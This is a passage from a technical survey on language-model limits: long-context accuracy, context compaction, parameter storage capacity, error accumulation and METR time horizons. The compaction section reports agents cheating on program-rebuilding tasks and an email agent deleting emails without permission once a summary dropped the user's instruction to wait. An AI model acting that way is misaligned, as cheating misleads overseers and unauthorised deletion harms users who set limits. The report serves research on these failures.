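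| Mathematical errors | 341 | 126 |
| Invalid or cut-off output | 11 | 90 |
| Total errors | 352 | 216 |
| Accuracy | 72.92% | 83.38% |

Of the agent's 126 mathematical errors, 60 came from choosing operators in the wrong order and 66 from wrong arithmetic.

All of these expressions fit easily into the models' windows, so the experiment doesn't test inputs that are too long. It shows that a model can benefit from outside memory long before its window is full. The agent could also write more, with up to 512 tokens in each call and 30,720 in total for 30 operators, while the single model could write at most 1,024. Only 11 of GLM-4.5-Air's answers were invalid or cut off, so running out of tokens was not the main direct cause of its errors, but a model with more room might have checked its work more carefully.

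### Accuracy as the window fills

Several leading models of 2026 have context windows of about a million tokens. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) lists 1 million for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, 1.05 million for GPT-5.4, and 400,000 for the older GPT-5.3-Codex. Window size doesn't measure how well a model uses the text. The paper cites a 2025 report by Hong, Troynikov and Huber, who found that models perform worse as the input gets longer, even when it contains the relevant information.

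Later tests had similar results. In *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026), all 26 models tested at both 32,000 and 128,000 tokens were less accurate at the longer length. Most also invented answers more often when asked about things the documents didn't mention. This rate rose from 3.4% to 12.4% for GLM-4.5-Air, and from 41.7% to 53.9% for Llama 3.3 70B.

*ATLAS* (2026) tested 26 models on inputs of 8,000 to a million tokens. Up to 128,000 tokens, most models' scores fell by roughly the same amount each time the input length doubled. Beyond that, the losses differed sharply between models. One group lost only 5 to 15 points between 128,000 and a million tokens, while GLM-4.7 fell from 30.1 points to 7.0 between 128,000 and 256,000 tokens, and Claude Opus 4.5 lost 12 points over that same range. Models that reason before they answer scored higher on average at every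 length and lost a smaller share of their score as inputs grew longer.

How well a model uses information also depends on where it appears in the text. *General Decision Models* (2026) tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GLM-5.3 and Jev, a model that only picks from a given set of answers. All three used evidence near the middle of the text least, even though the inputs had at most 16,000 tokens.

How much a model loses also depends on the task. In *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026), several leading models did well on texts of about 128,000 tokens, but their scores fell sharply on harder tasks. *LEAPS* (2026) tested 30 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, on up to 512,000 tokens. Models that score similarly on finding a fact in a long text scored differently on its tasks. As the text grew, the models got worse at tracking a changing state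 and at learning a pattern from examples. Models trained for reasoning often did worse than the base models they came from.

These results describe particular models, and the large differences between them suggest that training matters a lot. The theorems about finite windows can't explain any of these losses, because all the texts fitted in the window.

### How deployed agents compress their history

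Coding agents such as Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI usually handle a full window by compaction. The agent has its model summarize the work so far, then continues in a new context that starts with the summary. According to Salle and colleagues, most agents do this when the window is 90% to 95% full. Some agents also delete old tool outputs, which are often long, and keep a note of which tool ran.

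The agent often still has the full history on disk, but writing a fresh summary from it whenever the user asks something would be slow and expensive. *Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) estimates that for a session of 800,000 tokens, a new summary of 100,000 tokens from Claude Fable 5 would cost $13 and take at least 26 minutes. Agents therefore build each summary on the previous one, so anything one summary omits is missing from all later ones unless the agent finds it again elsewhere.

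Tirmazi and colleagues prove that compaction is equivalent to a problem called one-way communication. One person knows the history and sends a single message to another, who must answer a question from that message alone. The sender doesn't know the question, just as an agent doesn't know what the user will ask after compaction. The shortest message that keeps the error rate below a given level is also the shortest possible summary. Tirmazi and colleagues also prove that for some sets of questions, keeping a selection of the original items takes more space than writing a new message, by a factor that grows with log n.

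This equivalence makes it possible to compare a real system with a nearly optimal one. Tirmazi and colleagues gave Anthropic's compaction service a list of 15,000 items and said that it would later be asked only whether a given item was on the list. A Bloom filter, a standard way to store such a list, sets a few bits in a table for each item and later checks whether all the bits for a queried item are set. With a table of about 18 kilobytes, it would wrongly report an unlisted item as present about 1% of the time and would never miss a listed one. After compaction, the model's answers were hardly better than guesses and far worse than those of a Bloom filter of the same size. A control experiment confirmed that compaction had caused the loss. The task was unusual for a service designed to summarise conversations, but the result shows that a written summary can be much worse than the available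 space would allow.

Compaction often does little harm on ordinary agent benchmarks. Salle and colleagues ran agents on three sets of long tasks: reproducing research papers, rebuilding programs from scratch, and training small language models. They triggered compaction at different points between 160,000 and 380,000 tokens. The GPT models compacted their context an average of 15 to 28 times per run at the lowest setting and at most about twice at the highest. The setting had no clear effect on the scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, but GPT-5.3-Codex's score on the research papers fell from about 0.60 to 0.38 at the lowest setting. *You don't need long context* (2026) also found that frequent compaction reduces accuracy little or not at all on many long tasks, and that it reduces the computation needed to produce each new token.

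Salle and colleagues point out that these tasks suit compaction because the goal stays the same throughout and the agent can reread its work in files. Compaction is less suited to tasks that depend on nearly every line of a long input. They cite a test by Zhang, Kraska and Khattab in which an agent that used compaction scored 70.5 on a web-research benchmark but 0.1 on a task of this kind. Zhang and colleagues' alternative stores the input outside the window and lets the model search it with programs and call itself on parts of it.

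Access to the old text helps an agent only if the agent uses it well. When Salle and colleagues saved the full history to a file and told the agent where to find it, no model did clearly better, and GPT-5.3-Codex did worse on the research papers.

### Instructions that disappear

Instructions about how to work are especially easy to lose, because they often exist only in the conversation. In the program-rebuilding tasks, the user's first message contained three rules against cheating, such as a ban on using the internet. The first summary left out about one of them on average, and the tenth left out about two. Claude Opus 4.6 left out an average of 0.51 rules per summary, compared with 2.73 for GPT-5.3-Codex. These omissions don't explain why agents started to cheat in these runs, because the cheating began before the first summary.

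Salle and colleagues also examined 44 coding sessions with real users. The summaries kept 81% of the users' requirements overall. They lost 6% of the requirements about what to build, but 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone.

In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of such a loss. They asked an agent based on the open model gpt-oss-120b to suggest emails for deletion, but told it not to act until they said so. Before compaction, it obeyed in all 100 sessions. Afterwards, when it received a user message to continue, it deleted emails without permission in 30 sessions. In 28 of those 30, the summary had left out the instruction to wait.

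Across a larger set of tests, the summaries kept an average of 17% of such instructions. This figure comes mostly from open models and from compression methods that the latest commercial agents may not use, so it may be too low for those agents. Summaries of short histories kept a much larger share, about 90% at 10,000 tokens in one type of session.

Wang and colleagues' simple remedy is a separate program that extracts the user's instructions, stores them outside the summary, and adds them to the context after each compaction. It kept more than 90% of the instructions, and the models then complied in 93% to 96% of the tests. In the email experiment, the researchers restated the instruction in the first message after compaction. The number of sessions with unauthorised deletions fell from 30 to 13, so in some sessions the agent deleted emails even with the instruction in its window.

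## A fixed number of parameters and what it can store

If information is neither in the context window nor in a file the agent can read, the model can only get it from its parameters. A model has a fixed number of parameters, each stored in a fixed number of bits, so they can hold only a limited amount of information.

### The limit set by the file

A model with P parameters of b bits each has P × b bits in total, which can take at most 2^(Pb) different settings. Suppose the model has to know N independent facts, each with T equally likely values. There are T^N possible lists of facts, and each list needs its own setting. Otherwise two different lists would produce the same model, and it would be wrong about at least one of them. So

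P × b ≥ N log₂ T

A birthday has 365 possible values, so storing one takes about 8.5 bits. A model with a billion 16-bit parameters has 16 billion bits, so it can store at most about 1.9 billion unrelated birthdays, however its developers train it.

Real models store much less than this. A small part of the gap exists because different parameter settings can define the same function. In the original transformer's feed-forward network, for example, reordering the 2,048 intermediate numbers doesn't change the output. But specifying their order takes only about 20,000 of the 34 million bits in the network's parameters. Most of the gap probably exists because training has no way to use every digit of the parameters as storage.

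### Facts in invented biographies

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how much factual knowledge a model can hold. They generated biographies of invented people, giving each person a birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and place of work. They drew each detail at random from a fixed list, except the place of work, which depended on the employer. Excluding the name, each person's details contain 47.6 bits of information.

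Allen-Zhu and Li measure what a model has learned by the probability it gives to the correct value. Their data includes 300 universities, so knowing which one a person attended is worth log₂ 300, or 8.2 bits. A model that gives the right university a probability of one counts as having learned all 8.2 bits, and a model that gives it a probability of one half counts as having learned 7.2. They proved that, apart from small correction terms, the parameters must have at least as many bits as the model has learned by this measure.

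When each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, the best models stored slightly more than 2 bits per parameter, and none exceeded 2.3. This held for both deep and shallow models with between 1 million and 500 million parameters. At 2 bits per parameter, a model would need about 260 million parameters to store the biographies of ten million people, which contain about 516 million bits including the names. When each fact appeared only 100 times, capacity fell to about 1 bit per parameter.

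Junk text in the training data can reduce the figure much further. In one experiment, seven eighths of the training tokens were junk, and each useful fact appeared 100 times. The models stored only a twentieth as much useful knowledge as they did without the junk. When every useful text began with a special token, they stored half as much. Training text from the web contains many facts that appear rarely and a lot of junk, so a commercial model may store far fewer than 2 bits of useful facts per parameter.

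### Random tokens

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained models on random sequences instead of text. Each sequence had 64 tokens, each chosen at random from 2,048 possibilities, so every token carries exactly 11 bits, every sequence carries 704, and no sequence helps to predict another. A sequence the model has memorised can be compressed into fewer bits using the model's probabilities, and the number of bits saved measures how much the model has memorised.

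Small data sets went into the models completely. As the data sets grew, the total reached a plateau. A model with 6.86 million parameters stopped at 25.1 million bits, as much as 35,700 sequences contain. Across models with up to 20 million parameters, the average was about 3.6 bits per parameter. (Morris and colleagues also trained models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, but used those to test how well one can detect whether a text was in the training data.)

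Increasing precision from 16 to 32 bits raised average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so most of the extra bits added no capacity. Allen-Zhu and Li found that rounding trained 16-bit parameters to 8 bits removed almost no knowledge, but rounding them to 4 bits cut capacity from 2 bits per parameter to 0.7.

The figures of 2 and 3.6 measure different things. Morris and colleagues count every bit of a meaningless sequence. Allen-Zhu and Li count only the facts, although their models also had to learn the English sentences that express them and to recognise the same fact in many wordings. This extra learning let the models answer questions, such as when a given person was born, after a little further training. Allen-Zhu and Li had earlier found that models shown each biography in only one wording could memorise it word for word and still fail almost all such questions.

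Neither figure is a theorem about transformers. Both show what a particular training method achieved, and a better one might store more.

### The smallest model for a list of facts

Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit Inside a Transformer?*, looked for the smallest transformer that can memorise a list of facts without any errors. Their facts have the form (Paris, capital of, France), but with the last item chosen at random, and each entity has its own token. For each list they tried many training settings, with up to 40,000 passes through the list. In models with one layer, the vector length d needed for N facts was close to

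d = 2.756 ln(N + 80.6) − 10.09

This gives about 3 for 45 facts and about 20 for 49,920. Basareh and colleagues conclude that capacity grows exponentially with vector length and that large language models may be able to store much more than earlier measurements indicated.

The formula leaves out the embedding table, which contains most of the parameters. The table has one row for each entity, so it grows with the list. In the model for 49,920 facts, the layer has 4,617 parameters and the embedding table has about 316,000. The facts contain about 700,000 bits. Even at 32 bits per parameter, the layer could hold only 148,000 bits, so the rest must be in the table. When Basareh and colleagues counted all the parameters, they got 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter for the six longest lists, almost exactly Allen-Zhu and Li's figure. A commercial model's vocabulary does not grow with the number of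 facts, and the experiment doesn't test whether the formula still holds with a table of fixed size.

| Study | What the models stored | Largest model | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Facts in biographies, 1,000 presentations | 500 million parameters | About 2 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Facts in biographies, 100 presentations | 500 million parameters | About 1 |
| Morris and colleagues | Random tokens | 20 million parameters | About 3.6 |
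| Basareh and colleagues | Random facts, one token per entity | About 320,000 parameters | 2.04 to 2.19 |

Basareh and colleagues also cite a proof by Kajitsuka and Sato that roughly √N parameters are enough to memorise N facts. About 1,000 parameters would then be enough for a million yes-or-no facts. This is consistent with the limit set by the file's size, because each parameter would need at least 1,000 bits. The result therefore has little relevance to models with 16-bit parameters.

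Lists with regularities needed smaller models. If one relation is "sibling of", a model that has stored that Anna is Ben's sibling doesn't have to store separately that Ben is Anna's. The models used such rules only after a thorough search for good training settings. When the search was limited to two settings, lists with and without regularities needed models of the same size.

### A trillion parameters and a training corpus

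At 2 to 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters holds 250 to 450 gigabytes of information. Its file, at 16 bits per parameter, takes up 2,000 gigabytes. The capacity estimate extrapolates far beyond the measurements, since the model is 2,000 times the size of the largest in Allen-Zhu and Li's main experiments and 50,000 times the size of the largest whose capacity Morris and colleagues measured.

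Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens. At about four bytes per token, that is 60 terabytes of text. (They give 7 terabytes, which would be less than half a byte per token.) The trillion-parameter model could hold less than a hundredth of this text uncompressed. Even if good compression shrank the text to a tenth of its size, it would take up more than 13 times the higher estimate of 450 gigabytes. The model with 8 billion parameters could hold only about 3.6 gigabytes.

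Facts take up much less room than the text that expresses them. Allen-Zhu and Li believe that English Wikipedia and all English textbooks together contain fewer than 14 billion bits of knowledge, which would fit into a model with 7 billion parameters. That is less than 0.7 bits per word, which is too little to include the wording. The estimate is rough, because nobody has a list of all the facts in a textbook.

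Morris and colleagues distinguish memorisation from generalisation to find out what a model does when its training text exceeds its capacity. A model that can add can complete "17 + 25 =" without having memorised the answer. They therefore compare the trained model with a reference model that stands for general knowledge of the language. If a sentence takes 60 bits to encode with the reference model and 20 with the trained model's help, the trained model has memorised 40 bits of it. If the reference model also needs only 20, the trained model has memorised nothing specific to the sentence. A stronger reference model leaves less to count as memorisation, so the result depends on which one they choose.

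On ordinary web text, the models first memorised individual passages. Their predictions on new text got worse as the amount of training text approached their capacity, then improved quickly once it exceeded that capacity. Morris and colleagues suggest that a model that can no longer store each passage separately has to use the same parameters for what many passages have in common. This saves space and improves predictions on new text.

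With enough training text, the models could complete passages from it hardly more often than passages that were not in it. But the researchers had carefully removed duplicates. A famous poem may appear thousands of times in a real corpus, and a model can still memorize it through repetition, as with the biographies. A full model loses the details of individual texts but may keep improving at whatever those texts share.

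### Estimating the size of closed models

Companies often keep the number of parameters in their models secret. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, tries to estimate it from how many questions about obscure facts a model answers correctly. The test has 1,400 questions at seven levels of difficulty, on facts such as the year a little-known museum opened or the field of a rarely cited researcher. A model can't work out these facts by reasoning, so it must have stored them to answer correctly.

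Li gave the test to 93 open models with known sizes, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. Accuracy rose by about 16 percentage points for each tenfold increase in size. This relationship can be used to estimate a closed model's size from its score. The estimate for GPT-5.5 is 4.7 trillion parameters, with a 90% interval from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion, and the estimate for Claude Fable 5 is 3.5 trillion, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 11.2 trillion.

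The limit on bits per parameter matters less to the estimate than the paper's framing suggests. A founding year carries about nine bits, so even 1,400 such answers would fit into about 6,300 parameters. The estimate works only if the questions are a fair sample of a huge number of equally obscure facts and the closed models learned from roughly the same kind of text as the open ones.

It also counts a refusal to answer as ignorance. The estimate for Claude Opus falls from 892 billion parameters for version 4.5 to 236 billion for version 4.8. Li attributes the drop to more frequent refusals rather than smaller models. Estimates for models that refuse often are therefore closer to lower bounds.

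The first version of the paper, from April 2026, estimated that GPT-5.5 has 9.7 trillion parameters. Sturb and LawrenceC, in *sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes* (2026), then found that the code did not score answers as the paper described, and that the estimates depended heavily on the penalty for wrong answers. Li removed the penalty and 89 faulty questions. Because one change in scoring can halve an estimate, there is good reason to read these numbers as orders of magnitude.

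Many large models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Their scores followed the total number of parameters more closely than the number in use. This result doesn't depend on the closed models, and it fits Allen-Zhu and Li's finding that such models lose little storage capacity.

Li also found no clear improvement over time among open models of the same size. Accuracy rose by 0.13 percentage points a month, with a 95% interval from −0.04 to 0.33. On GPQA Diamond, a test of scientific reasoning, scores at a given size rose by about two points a month. Developers have apparently learned to get much more reasoning out of a given number of parameters, but not many more facts. (The upper end of the interval would still allow about four points a year.)

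### What frozen parameters prevent

A deployed model's parameters usually stay fixed, so a mistake that a user corrects today may return in tomorrow's session. The correction does not change the model unless its developers train it again.

Within a session, however, a model can learn from its context. A user might give three examples of how a company turns order codes into delivery dates, then ask about a fourth code. Attention lets the model use the examples when it processes the new code, so it may apply a rule that was not in its training text. The model learned general ways of finding and using patterns during training, and the examples supply the particular pattern. It can also use a fact it has just looked up, and an agent can save notes in a file for later sessions.

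The context holds far less than the parameters. A window of a million tokens can hold at most about 17.6 million bits, while a trillion parameters at 2 bits each hold over 100,000 times as much.

### Updating parameters during use

Researchers can change a model's parameters after deployment in several ways. Some methods train the model briefly on examples of the current task and then restore the old parameters. Others keep the changes as the model moves from task to task.

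*Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, 2026) compared such lasting changes with learning in context. An agent based on the 9-billion-parameter model Qwen3.5-9B was given a series of tasks in each of four environments: a code repository, a file system, a simulated laboratory and a database. The 109 tasks were related within each environment, so experience with one could help with the next. Only the agent's first attempts at each task, made before it could learn from that task, counted towards its score.

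One method placed records of earlier attempts and their results in the context. Another used GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that makes the model more likely to repeat what it did in attempts that scored above average. It trained a small adapter and left the original parameters unchanged. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, this kind of adapter has about 262,000 adjustable numbers, compared with 16.8 million in the full matrix.

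| Method | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| No adaptation | 28.8% |
| Best method with earlier attempts in the context | 49.4% |
| The same method with GRPO | 51.6% |

Putting earlier attempts in the context helped far more than the additional training. With them, the agent spent less time looking things up, but it often skipped inspecting the current task or checking its result. GRPO partly restored the inspecting and checking. A third method, which trained the model to imitate the predictions it makes when it also sees a successful attempt or feedback, had mixed effects.

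In some ways, this experiment favours learning in context. Each series had only 21 to 44 tasks, and over thousands of tasks, old and new experience would compete for room in the context window. But GRPO had an automatic grader for every attempt, which an agent at work often lacks. In another study, by Fallah and colleagues and cited by Mirtaheri and colleagues, weight updates beat learning in context on a task with adversarial instructions.

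*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compares methods for adapting a model to new subjects, changing facts and experience that builds up over many sessions. Methods that rewrite the prompt adapted quickly to each new stage but did worse on later ones. Reinforcement learning during use was best at learning changed facts, though it was very sensitive to errors in the reward signal. So whether a model needs to change its parameters depends on the kind of change it has to adapt to.

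Updating the parameters doesn't increase their capacity. If a model is already full, new knowledge has to displace existing knowledge or share parameters with it, and an update that helps with one task can make the model worse at others.

*In-Cell Learning* (2026) argues that the main practical obstacle to updating a deployed model is the loss of its certification, not the computing time. Benchmark results, safety reviews and integration tests apply to one set of parameters. The paper proposes a way for a model to learn without changing the released file. But if the model behaves differently after learning, tests of its earlier behaviour may no longer apply, even though the file is the same.

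## How errors accumulate over long tasks

A task that takes thousands of steps leaves room for thousands of mistakes. The argument that this dooms language models usually goes under the name of Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks. Suppose that each step goes wrong with probability e, that the steps are independent, and that one wrong step ruins the whole task. The chance of getting through n steps is then

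P(success) = (1 − e)ⁿ

A system that gets 99.9% of its steps right completes a 1,000-step task 37% of the time and a 10,000-step task about once in 22,000 attempts. For any fixed error rate above zero, the chance of success approaches zero as the number of steps grows.

The same formula makes small improvements valuable. A system with error rate e per step completes about 0.69/e steps half the time, so going from 99% to 99.9% accuracy per step raises that length from 69 steps to 693. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha et al., 2025) points out that a gain that looks negligible on a test of single steps can therefore let a system finish tasks ten times as long. The paper makes this point in response to people who see progress slowing down.

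If every token counts as a step, a model that completes half its runs of 100,000 tokens must make fewer than seven fatal errors per million tokens. But few wrong tokens are fatal. A model that starts on a false line of reasoning can reread and reject it. So the argument depends on how often errors go uncorrected and whether they are independent.

### Repair and voting

A programmer who makes a mistake usually sees an error message and fixes it. If an agent makes errors at a rate of e per step and repairs a share c of them before they do any harm, the rate of unrepaired errors is e × (1 − c). With an error in 1% of steps, repairing 90% of errors raises the success rate over 1,000 steps from 0.004% to 37%, and repairing 99% raises it to 90%.

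To repair an error, an agent has to notice it while it can still be undone. An agent can't take back a sent email or restore a deleted file that had no backup, although it can check its work more carefully before such steps. Noticing an error can also be difficult, because checking an answer is sometimes as hard as finding it.

Voting is a way to correct errors without noticing them. The system makes three attempts at each step and keeps the answer that at least two of them agree on. If the attempts are independent and each is wrong with probability e, the vote can fail only when two or three of them are wrong, which has probability

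3e²(1 − e) + e³

For e = 1% this is about 0.03%. The table shows what more attempts would achieve.

| Attempts per step | Error per step after the vote | Success over 1,000 steps | Success over 1,000,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.004% | Practically zero |
| 3 | 0.03% | 74% | Practically zero |
| 5 | 0.001% | 99% | 0.005% |
| 7 | 0.00003% | 99.97% | 71% |
| 9 | 0.000001% | 99.999% | 99% |

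Each extra pair of attempts cuts the error rate by a factor of about 30, so a task a thousand times as long needs only about four more attempts per step. Under the argument's own assumption of independence, a system can therefore prevent exponential decay with little extra computation, provided that it can split the task into steps and tell whether two answers are the same. Comparing answers is easy for moves in a puzzle but hard for paragraphs of an essay, because two good paragraphs may have no sentence in common.

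### Errors that repeat

A model's repeated attempts at the same step are not independent, because they share the same parameters and the same text. If an instruction is ambiguous, or the model learned a wrong date in training, every attempt is likely to go wrong in the same way.

Suppose the model fails on every attempt at one step in a thousand, and makes random errors in another 0.9% of steps. Its total error rate is still about 1%. Taking a majority vote among three attempts at each step removes almost all the random errors, but the success rate over 1,000 steps is only 29%, compared with 74% if all the errors were random. More votes can't raise it above 37%, because voting doesn't fix the steps where every attempt fails. Voting also does harm at any step where the model is more likely to give a particular wrong answer than the right one. If 60% of attempts give that wrong answer, a vote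 among three attempts selects it 65% of the time.

Using different prompts or differently trained models can make the errors less alike, but models trained on much the same text may still share many of them.

However, long tasks can be easier than the formula implies when the steps of a run are dependent. Suppose an agent misunderstands its instructions in half of its runs and gets 2% of steps wrong in those runs, but makes no errors in the rest. Its average error rate is 1%, but it completes 50% of tasks with 1,000 steps. If the errors were spread evenly, it would complete only 0.004%. The average error rate is therefore a poor guide to success over a long task unless one also knows how the errors cluster.

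### The Towers of Hanoi

In the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, the player moves a stack of discs from one of three pegs to another, one disc at a time, and may never put a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution for N discs has 2ᴺ − 1 moves, or 31 for five discs, 1,023 for ten and 1,048,575 for twenty.

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee and colleagues (2025) at Apple used this puzzle and three others to compare reasoning models, such as DeepSeek's R1, with counterparts that answer without a long chain of thought, such as DeepSeek's V3. The counterparts did as well or better on small puzzles, and the reasoning models did better on medium ones. On large puzzles, the accuracy of both fell to zero. They concluded that reasoning models run into the same fundamental limitations, but on larger puzzles.

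Accumulated errors can explain a collapse to zero, though. A model that gets 1% of moves wrong, and never repairs an error, would solve 73% of puzzles with five discs, 28% with seven and 0.003% with ten, because larger puzzles take more moves. Accumulated errors explain less well why, beyond a certain difficulty, the reasoning models wrote shorter chains of thought although they had tokens left.

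*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) appeared in the same month, and its human co-author credits Anthropic's model Claude Opus with most of the writing. It attributes much of the collapse to the test design, which required models to list every move. At an assumed ten tokens per move, 13 discs would take about 82,000 tokens, more than the models' output limit of 64,000. Ten discs would take only about 10,000, so the limit cannot explain failures at that size unless the models cut their lists short.

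The *Comment* also points out that some of the puzzles had no solution. In the river-crossing puzzle, six or more pairs can't cross in a three-person boat without breaking the rules, but the scoring counted a model's failure to find a way as a mistake. This objection is right about those items but doesn't affect the Hanoi results. A further objection is that the length of a solution is a poor measure of difficulty. In Hanoi, a simple rule determines every move, while a river crossing with far fewer moves may require a search.

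*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson et al., 2025) describes a different system, MAKER, which solved the same puzzle with 20 discs, making over a million moves without an error. Each call to the model decided one move, given the current position and a stated strategy. The system repeated the call until one answer had come up three more times than any other.

If only one wrong answer competes with the right one, the wrong answer wins such a race with probability

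eᵏ / (eᵏ + (1 − e)ᵏ)

where k is the required lead. With k = 3 and an error rate of 1%, this is about one in a million, so a run of 1,048,575 moves would succeed 34% of the time. With an error rate of 0.3%, it would succeed 97% of the time. Most moves need only three calls, because the first three answers usually agree, and the number of undecided moves then shrinks exponentially with each further round.

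A few moves needed many more rounds than the rest, which is a sign of correlated errors. Meyerson and colleagues reduced these errors by discarding suspicious answers, such as overly long ones, before the vote.

The experiment refutes the claim that a system built on a language model must fail somewhere in a million dependent steps. It tests only execution, because Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy and the division into steps. An agent with an open-ended task has to find both for itself.

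### The effect of a model's own mistakes

MAKER also starts each move with a clean context, which never includes the model's earlier errors. Sinha and colleagues found that having earlier errors in the context worsens performance. They gave models everything needed for a simple task, so that failures could not come from missing knowledge or poor planning. In each turn, the model looked up the numbers assigned to certain words and added them to a running total.

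Accuracy fell with each successive turn. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the earlier answers in the model's context so that a chosen share were wrong. The more of them were wrong, the more often the model made a new mistake. Some of the decline remained even when all the earlier answers were correct, which fits other evidence that models get worse as their context fills up. Earlier mistakes still affected larger models, but largely did not affect models that reasoned before each answer.

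This contradicts the assumption that steps are independent, since an agent's past errors make further errors more likely. It doesn't change the formula (1 − e)ⁿ, which assumes that the first error ends the task, but it matters for tasks in which the agent could have recovered.

### Measuring tasks in human time

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person, because most real tasks don't divide into equal, countable steps. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and its 80% horizon is the length at which it succeeds four times out of five. Kwa and colleagues introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). They timed people with relevant expertise on software and research-engineering tasks and ran AI agents on the same tasks.

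Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains that each model attempts each task about eight times. METR then fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the logarithm of the time the task takes a human, and reads the horizons off the curve. A two-hour horizon refers to this human time. The agent may finish in ten minutes or use far more tokens than a person could read.

The 50% horizon doubled roughly every seven months from 2019, and possibly faster from 2024. Kwa and colleagues attribute the increase mainly to models being more reliable and adapting better to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use. If so, models can complete longer tasks partly because they recover from more of their errors, which makes the assumption that errors are irreversible less accurate.

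### A half-life for agents

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of human time. This is LeCun's formula with minutes in place of steps. If h is the 50% horizon, the chance of completing a task of length t is

S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

The horizon then works like a half-life. An agent that completes one day's work half the time completes two days' work a quarter of the time, so being able to do one day's work doesn't imply being able to do two.

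Under the model, the 50% horizon determines every other horizon. The 80% horizon should be ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or about 0.32, times as long. The 99% horizon should be about one-seventieth as long, so an agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would be 99% reliable only on tasks of about 14 minutes or less.

Ord compared his prediction with Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizons of 59 and 15 minutes and considered the difference within the margin of error. The results for later models on METR's original set of tasks were further from his prediction. The figures for o3 and GPT-5 come from tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, and those for Claude Opus 4.5 come from METR.

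| Model | 50% horizon (minutes) | 80% horizon (minutes) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | | | 0.32 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 | 15 | 0.25 |
| o3 | 92 | 20 | 0.22 |
| GPT-5 | 137 | 25 | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 27 | 0.09 |

The 50% horizon for Claude Opus 4.5 is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Even if it were at the bottom of that interval, an 80% horizon of 27 minutes would be only 0.25 times as long.

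Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that among tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes, the longer ones are hardly any harder for AI. All four 80% horizons in the table fall in this range, which adds to their uncertainty because a small change in the success rate can move them a long way.

A low ratio means the success rate drops early and then declines slowly. Ord changed his mind in 2026 and concluded that the failure rate of AI agents systematically declines as a task goes on. If he is right, an agent that gets through the first hour without failing is less likely to fail in the second.

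### Tasks of mixed difficulty

The curve can also fall off in this way if each task has a constant failure rate but the rates differ between tasks. Suppose that at every length, 40% of tasks are hard for an agent and 60% are easy. Its half-life is 30 minutes on hard tasks and 18 hours on easy ones. Its overall success rate drops to 80% for tasks of about 28 minutes, mostly because it fails hard ones. The rate reaches 50% only at about 286 minutes, and at that length the agent fails almost every hard task but still completes most easy ones. These horizons nearly match those of Claude Opus 4.5, although the failure rate never changes during a task.

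Ord had mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved how little the horizon curve can settle. The curve that METR fits has the form

S(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where β sets how steeply success declines. Whenever the ratio of the 80% to the 50% horizon is a quarter or less, some mixture of constant failure rates produces exactly this curve. Rates that rise during each task can produce it too, if difficulty varies enough. The underlying trouble is that METR observes each task at only one length, so a longer task is always a different task.

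Repeated runs of the same task provide more information. If the failure rate is constant, succeeding twice at a task is as likely as succeeding once at a task twice as long and equally hard per minute. Requiring four successes in a row should therefore cut the 50% horizon to a quarter. The same holds for a mix of tasks with different constant failure rates, as long as the mix is the same at every length. According to Zhao, Merlet Echavarría found that requiring four successes shortened METR's horizons by a factor of only about 2.3 to 2.4.

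Runs of the same task tend to succeed or fail together more than constant failure rates predict. Zhao's estimates for five leading models on METR's original tasks are evidence against a constant or falling average failure rate, but only under several assumptions that the data can't verify. On the revised set, the result depends on how METR obtained the human completion times. Either a failure rate that rises during a task or human times that measure difficulty only loosely would explain the pattern. Zhao thinks only experiments with the same task at several lengths can show which explanation is right.

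Nguyen and Fithian's count, as Zhao reports it, supports the same conclusion. In 83% of cases, a model's runs at a task all succeeded or all failed, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent. This limits how much voting over whole tasks can help. If a model fails in all eight runs, there is no correct answer to vote for, so the system has to split the task up, use another model or find some other way to detect the error.

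### The latest measurements

METR's time horizons have become less precise as models have improved, because few of its tasks are long enough to challenge newer models. In January, *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) introduced a revised set of 228 tasks, 31 of which take a person eight hours or more. In May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gave a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks.

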